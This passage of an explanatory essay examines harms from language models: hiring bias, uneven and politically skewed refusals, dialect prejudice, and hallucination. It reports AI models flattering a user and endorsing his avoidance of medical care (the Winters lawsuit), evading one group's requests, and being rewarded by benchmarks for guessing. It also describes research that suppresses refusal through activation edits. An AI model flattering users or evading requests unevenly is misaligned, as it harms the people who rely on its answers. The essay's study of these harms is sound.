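The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points and changed the share of candidates accepted. In the realistic setting, one Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%, while the Mistral model's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Closing a 12-point race gap by accepting more of the disfavoured group would raise the overall rate by only about six points, so the edit probably made the Gemma model more lenient in general. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for that.

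The edit also requires access to the activations. Developers and anyone who runs an open model have that access, but an employer who pays to use a commercial model normally doesn't. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open models.

### Conflicting results in 2026

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in the audit by Gao and colleagues that significantly favoured White names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. The 13 later models either showed no significant race gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites an earlier evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions that found a preference for women in nearly all of them.

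Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as techniques improved, brought them closer to it. Their results fit that account, but they included only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of training. Most of the newer models in their study would have given a small advantage to an applicant with a distinctively Black name. This is still an output harm, because a different applicant loses the interview, and Gao and colleagues regard bias in either direction as unfair.

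Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias in five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. In the yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, well within what chance could produce.

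Their results also showed a weakness in paired audits. When the models had to rank four copies of the same application under different names, they ranked them as tied every time. Asked what the request was for, they usually identified it as a fairness test. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties could reflect fairness, recognition of the test or the otherwise identical text. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, and the models then said without prompting that it was about fairness only 2% of the time. The disguised version showed no racial gap either. Appearing first in the list moved candidates up the ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any that race had.

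This is better news for applicants than the 2025 results, but Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for hiring. The models Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked fair with short prompts, so an employer can't tell from Vohra and Ravikiran's results whether the newer models stay fair when the prompt contains a careers page and a demand for the top 10%.

The answer can also depend on which decision the model makes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

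Those versions differed not only in name, title and pronouns but also in wording, with terms such as "empathetic" in the female ones and "decisive" in the male ones. Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same descriptions for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. The wording therefore explains part of the original gap. But an employer who checks only interview decisions for bias could miss a pay gap that favours the other sex.

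### Why a filter on single answers misses the harm

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh et al., 2022) distinguishes instance harm, which a single output can cause, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that describes doctors as male far more often than not may cause a distributional harm.

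A classifier can block instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen because they are harmful on their own, but a score of "six out of ten" is harmful only if the same CV would have scored higher under another name. A screening system could rescore each CV with the name changed and flag any difference. This would mean auditing pairs of scores for live applicants instead of filtering single answers, and the CV would still contain other clues to the applicant's background, such as their college.

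Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs from each of two equally qualified groups. It recommends interviews for 500 people in the first group and 440 in the second. No single decision looks wrong, since the model rejects at least half of each group and a reviewer could probably find a plausible reason in any file. The second group has lost 60 interviews, but the employer can't tell from its records which people should have had them.

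As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The model passes this four-fifths rule because the ratio here is 440/500 = 0.88. The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. A 12-point gap passes if the rates are 90% and 78%, a ratio of 0.87, but fails if they are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6.

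A significance test asks how easily chance could have produced the gap. For two groups of *n* people each,

*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √(2*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the groups' interview rates and *r* is the overall rate. With rates of 0.50 and 0.44 and 1,000 CVs per group, *z* is about 2.7. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time. With only 100 CVs per group and the same rates, *z* is about 0.85, and chance would produce such a gap about 40% of the time. A small employer could use a biased model for years without being able to detect the bias, whereas a company that supplies the model to thousands of employers could have enough data in a day.

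A paired audit can detect the same gap with fewer CVs. Suppose the 1,000 CVs in each group are identical apart from the names. The model recommends 420 under both names, 80 only under the first and 20 only under the second. The totals are still 500 and 440, but now *z* = (80 − 20)/√(80 + 20) = 6. With 100 CVs in each group and the same proportions, *z* would be about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. An employer's own records contain no such pairs, and real applicants differ in their qualifications, so a gap in those records doesn't prove that the model is biased.

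### Choosing a standard of fairness

Groups of applicants may contain different proportions of suitable people, for example because one group had worse schools. In that case, an instruction to "remove the bias" is ambiguous. It could mean interviewing the same share of each group, making mistakes at the same rate for each group, or ensuring that recommended applicants are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they belong to.

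Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why these aims conflict. She was studying tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime, but her identity applies to any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In hiring, the symbols have these meanings:

- *p* is the share of a group's applicants who are suitable for the job.
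- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model recommends.

The identity follows from counting applicants. Suppose two groups have 1,000 each, and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both.

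| | Group A (*p* = 0.5) | Group B (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Interview rate | 50% | 20% |

In both groups, 80% of recommended applicants are suitable, and 80% of suitable applicants get an interview. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The interview rates also fail the four-fifths rule, since group B's rate is only 0.4 times group A's. If the employer equalised the rates by interviewing 500 people from group B, at most 200 of them would be suitable, and the PPV for that group would fall to 0.4 or less.

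The conflict disappears if the groups have the same *p* or the model never makes a mistake, and it shrinks as the groups' values of *p* get closer. With *p* at 0.5 and 0.45, the false-positive rates would be 20% and about 16%, a difference many employers might accept. This helps explain why some researchers think developers can meet several standards approximately, even though they can't meet all of them exactly.

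Paired audits avoid the conflict because both versions of a CV describe the same qualifications. They test one standard, that the same CV should get the same answer. Karvonen and Marks's edit also works towards that standard, but it wouldn't equalise interview rates between groups whose CVs differ. An employer who prefers one of the other standards also has to estimate *p* from something like managers' performance reviews, which may themselves be biased.

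### Mobley v. Workday

The first large US lawsuit over this kind of harm concerns Workday, a company whose software helps employers screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025, the federal court in northern California provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim. In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

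More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing on the proposed class action is due in March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

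Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue. It says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

If customers did use the features in very different ways, a gap between groups in their combined results could hide fair results at some employers and very unfair ones at others, and it would be hard to blame Workday for all of it. But a single applicant can rarely prove a harm that appears only across many applicants. If the court made everyone sue separately, each plaintiff would have only one rejection to show and would often have no way of knowing whether the software had scored their application. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its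 software, so it is much better placed than most employers to compare results between groups.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by automated systems, but it never took effect. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes how, after two years of delays and a federal lawsuit, the state replaced the law with a narrower one, which the governor signed in May 2026. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

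The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. An employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated system to help make the decision. If the decision goes against them, the employer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. Applicants can then correct false personal data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the software. Developers must tell employers about the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data they trained it on.

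These rights are much more useful to an applicant whose CV the model misread than to one whose score is low because of a consistent bias. The right to correct data doesn't cover scores or predictions, and a reviewer who reads one file sees only one score. An impact assessment could at least have prompted someone to compare scores across groups. The European Union, by contrast, classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires checks on them.

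Colorado addresses the question of blame in the Workday case, though only under state law. If an automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide the fault between the developer and the employer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay damages for its own part in the discrimination.

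Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the new notice and review duties. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Until the provision expires in 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the Attorney General can sue.

The Attorney General's office published revised draft rules in October 2026 and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define those violations. The timing is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of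 a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the earlier law. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, published six weeks later, still gives 1 January 2027 as the compliance date.

An employer could give every required notice on time and offer every required review while its model kept selecting 440 interviewees from one group for every 500 from the other. Applicants could still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, which the new law leaves in place. To prove the pattern, they would need the employer's or developer's records of how the model had treated other applicants.

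## Refusals that hide or create bias

Refusing can't protect a job applicant from a biased score, but it may help more when a user asks a model directly for a prejudiced judgment, such as which nationality makes the best employees. Developers train models to decline many of these questions, as they do with requests for weapons. But a refusal hides from testers what the model would otherwise have answered, and refusals can affect some groups more than others.

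### Bias tests that treat a refusal as fair

Many bias tests include questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as whether the older or the younger of two people forgot an appointment. The fair response is that there is no way to tell. A model with no stereotypes about age would pass, but so would a model that has learned many of them and declines to answer questions of this kind.

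In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two models apart by suppressing refusal. They wrote 4,800 questions, including ten wordings of each, that asked which of ten groups best fitted a description. Ten descriptions were flattering ("a promotable employee"), ten were damning ("a healthcare scammer") and ten were neutral ("a person who drinks water"). The groups came from 16 lists, including religions, races and body types.

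Himelstein and colleagues suppressed refusal in two ways. The first removed the refusal direction from the model's activations, much as Karvonen and Marks had removed the race direction, but did not edit the model's associations with race. The second subtracted the refusal direction at a single layer. They tried both methods with ten versions of the direction, and counted a question as answered if at least one attempt named exactly one group.

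| Model | Questions answered normally | Questions answered with refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 60% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B | 49% | 99% |
| Qwen 7B | 27% | 99% |
| Qwen 14B | 13% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 99% |

With refusal suppressed, Qwen 14B disproportionately chose Muslims as likely terrorists and overweight people for most of the damning descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B chose Black people as most likely to reoffend about 56% of the time, and Americans as the strongest job candidates about 91% of the time. Equal treatment would have given each group 10%.

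Refusal hid many of Qwen 14B's preferences but far fewer of Llama 3.1's, because Llama 3.1 already answered 92% of the questions. A tester could have discovered most of Llama 3.1's preferences just by asking the questions without a "can't tell" option. The same is true of the two Qwen2.5 models. All ten models are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the table is weak evidence of how much refusal hides in a current commercial chatbot.

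The edit might also have created the stereotypes instead of revealing them. To check, Himelstein and colleagues ran an established bias test, BBQ, on Llama 3.1 with and without the edit. The bias scores hardly changed, but this was a weak check because the edit only reduced refusals from 73% to 69%. When they removed the "can't tell" option, the edit cut refusals from 69% to 37% and stronger biases appeared. They also tried an automated jailbreak, but two runs produced clearly different biases, which suggests that jailbreaks are a poor tool for revealing a model's biases.

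Forcing a choice can also exaggerate bias, because a model that only slightly favours one group may still name it nearly every time. The results are therefore better evidence of which group a model favours than of how strongly it does so.

Refusal does prevent some harm. When someone asks Qwen 14B which religion produces terrorists, the model refuses to answer, so it demeans no one in that exchange. If the user wants material for a hate campaign, the request is misuse and refusal is the right safeguard. But the association remains in the model and could affect requests there is no reason to refuse, such as scoring a CV. Himelstein and colleagues suggest this may happen but didn't test it.

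### Prejudice about dialect

Earlier research had found evidence that hidden associations can affect a model's decisions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models with short texts in standard American English or African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. In one pair, the writer says either "I am so happy" or "I be so happy" on waking from a bad dream. The prompts never mentioned race.

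The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

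Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt gave only the dialect, the average rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. They argue that this is likely because common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

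GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also have differed in other ways. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in post-training. When asked directly whether "black" goes with bad things such as guilt or weapons, the version without post-training gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the post-trained version 8.1%. Both versions were also asked to assign the words "black" and "white" to items such as "wallet" and "revolver", where random pairing would give 50% biased answers. On this task, post-training raised the share of biased answers from 64.1% to 91.4%.

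They found that the post-trained model mostly processed "black" and "white" in this task as colours, and they think its training against racial bias was therefore not triggered. In a smaller Llama 3 model, inserting activations from a prompt explicitly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. However, if the model reads the words as colours, some of the 91.4% may reflect phrases such as "black mood" rather than a view of Black people. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colours, the post-trained model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the safeguard depends on the model recognising race, but weaker evidence that post-training made the model more prejudiced against people.

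Later tests found that the dialect bias had persisted. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning. They measured the gap for each trait as

*d* = (mean difference in score) / (standard deviation of the differences),

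where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated each tweet separately, all three rated standard English as more articulate, with *d* between about 0.6 and 0.7. The gap for determination was below 0.2. Most gaps widened when a model saw both tweets together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants against each other may therefore get more dialect bias than one who has it score them separately. An audit that only swaps the names on a CV would miss this bias, because the wording stays the same.

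Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the model which dialect each tweet was in often made the gap larger. This may not conflict with the 2024 result, where models were positive about African Americans when the prompt named them, because the two experiments tested different things. A model may have learned to speak well of a group in general and still mark down a text labelled with that group's dialect.

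*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether the writer of a sentence was a janitor or a software engineer, the model chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of 15 in standard English. The study was small and exploratory, and some sentence pairs differed in tone as well as dialect ("exhausted" became "tired as hell").

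Neither study found a complete remedy. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This narrowed the gap for half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but had mixed effects when the model compared them. Ullasci and colleagues had one model criticise each answer and another revise it, which reduced bias in all three models they tested. Unlike refusal, both methods try to correct the judgment, so they could in principle help someone whose text a model has to assess.

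### Measuring unequal refusals

A model can also refuse one group's requests more often than another's. To measure this, a tester writes matched requests that differ only in who is asking or which group the request is about. The tester then compares refusal rates between groups, just as auditors compare rates of interview offers in a paired hiring audit.

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs. The model refuses both versions in 130 pairs, only A's version in 30, only B's in 10 and neither in 30. It refuses 160/200 = 80% of A's versions and 140/200 = 70% of B's, so the gap is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 percentage points. The test statistic is (30 − 10)/√(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

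The right response to the gap depends on what the requests were. The model answered 40 requests for A and 60 for B. If they were harmless questions from members of each group, A's members got less help, and the model should refuse fewer of them. If they were requests for hateful text about each group, the model wrote more of it about B, and it should refuse more of them. A model that refused all 400 requests would have no gap in either case, so the tester has to report the refusal rates as well as the gap.

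### Refusals that depend on the user

Li, Chen and Saphra showed in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) that GPT-3.5's refusals depended on who seemed to be asking. They had the model write introductions for imaginary users, then put these in front of sensitive requests, including requests to argue for a political position. GPT-3.5 refused more often when the position clashed with the user's politics.

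| User's stated politics | Conservative requests refused | Liberal requests refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| Liberal | 76% | 40% | 58% |

The two groups of users have almost the same refusal rate when averaged over both kinds of request, so a tester who looked only at the averages would miss the pattern. The rates don't describe ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users but not others.

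GPT-3.5 also appeared to infer users' politics from the American football team they said they supported. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more closely the model's refusals to users who supported that team resembled its refusals to conservative users (a correlation of 0.42).

Users introduced as women, as younger people or as Asian-American got more refusals when they asked for dangerous or illegal information. This evidence is weaker because each group had only five introductions, and two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on these requests.

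In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a similar effect in a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Saying "I'm Black" instead of "I'm White" raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. A Qwen 3 model given the same prompts never refused.

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and 630 of them were replies to the user who said he was Black. A test that counted only outright refusals would have missed nearly all the difference between users. Some evasions may have come from confusion over a sentence fragment rather than caution, but the user's race shouldn't affect that either.

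Refusals nearly disappeared when Haq and Saldías signalled identity through dialect and left out the statement about race. They argue that writing in dialect therefore gets past a model's safeguards, but leaving out the statement probably explains most of the drop. Standard English prompts without it produced 95 evasions, compared with 116 for African American English.

### Refusals that depend on the target

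Requests for hateful text are misuse whichever group they target, so a model should refuse all of them. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on 800 such requests, each repeated for 41 groups. Among religions, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often for Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. Gemini and Llama refused more often for transgender people than for other men and women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

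Khorramrouz and Levy didn't investigate the cause, but safety training may contain more examples of hatred against the groups that suffer it most often. A developer can close the gap without weakening anyone's protection by making the model refuse more hateful requests about the less protected groups. An antisemitic article may do more damage than an anti-Taoist one, which might justify extra caution, but the model should refuse to write either.

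When a model refuses harmful requests about some groups more often than others, misuse and bias occur in the same exchange. The user intends the harm, but the uneven refusals that determine which groups suffer it are unintended. Testing the model with harmful requests about a single group can show whether the safeguard fails. Testing whether it fails some groups more than others requires requests that are identical except for the group named.

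### Political-bias tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2025, two of the largest developers published tests that count some refusals as political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

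- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving the model's own political opinion
- covering only one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on political bias than its earlier models. The worst of those, o3, scored 0.138. Unjustified refusals were rare, and the models were least neutral when answering emotionally charged liberal questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias, partly because few people ask about politics.

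OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour define what counts as a "valid reason" for refusing. If those rules allowed a model to refuse one side's arguments more often, the test wouldn't count those refusals as bias. GPT-5 also graded its own answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model that refuses to engage with some arguments fails to help users form their own judgments. It uses pairs of matched requests, such as one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Democrats'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models on 1,350 pairs, scoring even-handedness by whether the two answers in a pair were equally helpful and detailed.

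| Model | Even-handedness | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

The refusal rates don't show which side the models refused. A rate of 5% could mean 5% on each side, or 10% on one side and none on the other. The even-handedness score should detect the second case, because one answer in the pair would be much less helpful. Small differences in that score mean little, partly because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions.

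Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A model could therefore score well with such a grader by politely evading one side's requests, much as Gemma evaded the user who said he was Black.

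## False answers and learning to say "I don't know"

A model's output can cause harm without being biased, such as when someone acts on a false answer.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida in his fifties, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT's health advice kept him away from doctors until blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that this appears to be the first lawsuit alleging that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed someone who had asked it medical questions.

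### The pastor's lawsuit

Winters gives his side in *Winters Complaint* (2026), which Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation representing him, helped to file. He began using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in June 2024. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such advice became rarer as he used the model more, and that it began to offer him treatment plans and supplement doses.

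In June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home and then a worse one while preaching. ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It also suggested that his condition wouldn't count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it praised his "physiologically sound path to recovery". On 13 July he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he was in intensive care with a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots blocking arteries in his lungs.

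The chat logs can show what ChatGPT told Winters, but not whether the advice caused his injury. His lawyers give two accounts of the cause. In one, his doctors concluded that the clots had formed because he moved so little. In the other, smaller clots may already have been causing the dizziness, so the harm came from the delay in finding them. OpenAI could point out that Winters was often too dizzy to move much, and that the emergency staff who examined him after the episode in church told him he appeared stable. The lawyers also write that the model's disclaimers "disappeared", but they report that it mentioned a neurologist in June 2025 and said that some drugs could help "with a skilled provider".

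Winters makes eight legal claims, including that OpenAI designed the product defectively and failed to warn users. He wants damages and a court order suspending ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, until independent evaluators have reviewed its safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", that the terms of service make this clear, and that newer models are better at recognising when a user needs medical care.

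No ruling on his allegations had been reported by early December 2026. The same court is handling other lawsuits over GPT-4o that California's Judicial Council brought together from several counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a separate suit in which a family blames ChatGPT's false information for a fatal overdose. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled their daughter's epilepsy.

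Winters's lawyers say that OpenAI changed its usage policy in October 2025 to forbid people from seeking personalised medical advice without involving a licensed professional. A patient who asks anyway breaks the developer's rules, but this isn't misuse, because the patient doesn't intend to harm anyone.

### Errors that arise in training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a model hallucinates, or makes things up. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

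They trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Even if every statement in the training text were true, a model that fitted the text well would still produce some false ones. To prove this, they compare generating a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible falsehoods. Then

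error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is small after the first stage of training.

The inequality holds because both kinds of misjudgment lead to false output. If the model gives a falsehood enough probability to accept it, it will sometimes generate that falsehood. When it gives a true statement too little probability, the rest goes to alternatives that are mostly false. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If a model misjudges 10% of the test items, nearly 20% or more of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

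Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. It depends on having seen the date in training, preferably more than once. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that the hallucination rate on facts like these should be close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. They found no statistical reason for such errors on arithmetic, or on facts that appear many times.

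These results describe a model before post-training. They don't prove that a finished chatbot has to hallucinate, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations alongside this one. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Other researchers attribute hallucination to post-training with human feedback, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

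The last explanation fits Winters's allegations better than the birthday theory does, because he describes a model that kept endorsing what he was already doing. His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update it withdrew in April 2025, before the dizzy spells began, so the admission is only weak evidence about the version that advised him in June.

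### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers compete on discourage this. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess on such a test can gain a point but can't lose one, so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

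They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, along with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so that a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the model is 60% confident. Answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain. Under right-or-wrong marking the same answer is worth +0.6, so the model guesses.

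| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Value of answering at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints the cost at 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a threshold of 0.5, the older model would score −51 points per hundred questions and the newer one −4. Both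 scores are negative, so even the newer model answered too often. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so these error rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary conversation.

The scoring rule works well only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will keep answering and losing points. Earlier research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but those questions are much simpler than weeks of conversation about a patient's symptoms. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving a model the same questions at several thresholds to check that it abstains more as the penalty for an error rises.

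In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show convincingly through mathematics that marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. They call for "open rubric" tests, which state how they penalise errors. They want developers to add this rule to established benchmarks instead of creating more tests specifically for hallucination, which few developers compete on. Whether changing the marking would make finished chatbots more truthful depends on how much developers actually train their models to do well on these tests.

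### Why abstention and refusal need separate training

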